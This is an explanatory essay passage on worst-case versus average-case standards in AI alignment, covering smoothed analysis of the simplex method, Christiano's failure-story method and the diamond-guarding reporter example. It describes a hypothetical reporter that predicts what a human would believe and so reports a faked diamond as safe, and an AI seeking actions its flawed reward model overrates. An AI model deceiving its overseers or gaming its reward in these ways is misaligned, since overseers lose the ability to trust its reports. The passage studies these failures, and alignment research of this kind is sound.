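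Computer scientists have often found that a problem's worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to its usual difficulty. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, finds the best plan under linear constraints by moving between corners of the set of possible plans. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners, which takes about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 50. Yet companies had used the method successfully for decades, and still do. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later explained this success by showing that if we change the numbers in any problem slightly at random, the expected number of steps is polynomial. Hard problems are therefore rare, and a small random change usually makes them easy.

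Nobody has shown that Nayebi's hard cases are equally fragile. The term in D comes from allowing the two priors to differ arbitrarily, and a model trained on human writing doesn't start with arbitrary beliefs. The result is therefore more useful as a guide to what an efficient method must assume than as a forecast of how long alignment will take.

### A worst case without theorems

Paul Christiano has a doctorate in learning theory (Filan, 2021), but he uses "worst case" differently from learning theorists. In his method, a researcher proposes a way to train an aligned AI, then looks for any plausible story in which it fails. The story must fit what people know about machine learning, but it doesn't need to be likely, and the method doesn't involve proofs. If someone finds such a story, the researcher changes or abandons the proposal.

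Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated this in 2021 with an AI that guards a diamond. The developers want a second program, a reporter, to tell them whether the AI's internal state implies that the diamond is still there. They might train the reporter on cases where people can check the answer. This could fail if the reporter learns to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Its answers would be right in every training case, but if a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, it would report that the diamond was safe. The developers could respond by penalising complicated reporters. A critic would then describe a world in which predicting a person's beliefs is simpler than translating the AI's knowledge.

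Testing a proposal by thinking of ways it could fail takes an afternoon, while proving a theorem may take years, and the test applies to neural networks that no theory describes. It also avoids having to estimate how likely each failure is, which is very hard for systems that nobody has built. But it covers only the failures people think of, whereas a theorem covers every case its assumptions allow. The test can also be too strict. A training technique that would halve the risk from the next few models fails if it would break down for a much more capable model, even though a company with nothing better should probably use it.

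The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, now combines worst-case and average-case standards, since its matching sampling principle has to hold for every kind of network but only on average over questions.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Taylor and Kosoy disagree about whether our world lets a learner understand each danger before reaching it, and historians and scientists could study how often this has happened. Researchers can also measure how far trained models' beliefs differ from people's, which would show whether Nayebi's hard cases are typical.

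The right standard also depends on what determines the cases an AI will face. If they arise independently of the AI's weaknesses, its average performance on them is informative. If an attacker chooses them, or the AI searches for actions that its flawed reward model overrates, cases that would otherwise be rare become common, and a worst-case standard is much easier to justify.

Even the choice between a prior and a guarantee depends partly on the factual question of how likely the prior is to be badly wrong. Suppose one system has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if its prior is good and 50% if the prior is badly wrong. Another has a 2% risk in every world. The first is safer overall only if the chance of a badly wrong prior is below about 3.8%. People may disagree about that chance because they have different evidence, or because they trust their own judgement to different degrees.

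Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One person might run a system with a 1% chance of catastrophe because it would probably cure several diseases, while another would refuse because most of the people at risk had not agreed to it. Taylor's example of nuclear war involves both kinds of dispute. People could disagree about whether the chance that war would do good is 5% or one in a million, which is a question of fact. They could also disagree about how small the chance of error must be before a person or machine may take an irreversible step, which is a decision about risk that no theorem can settle.
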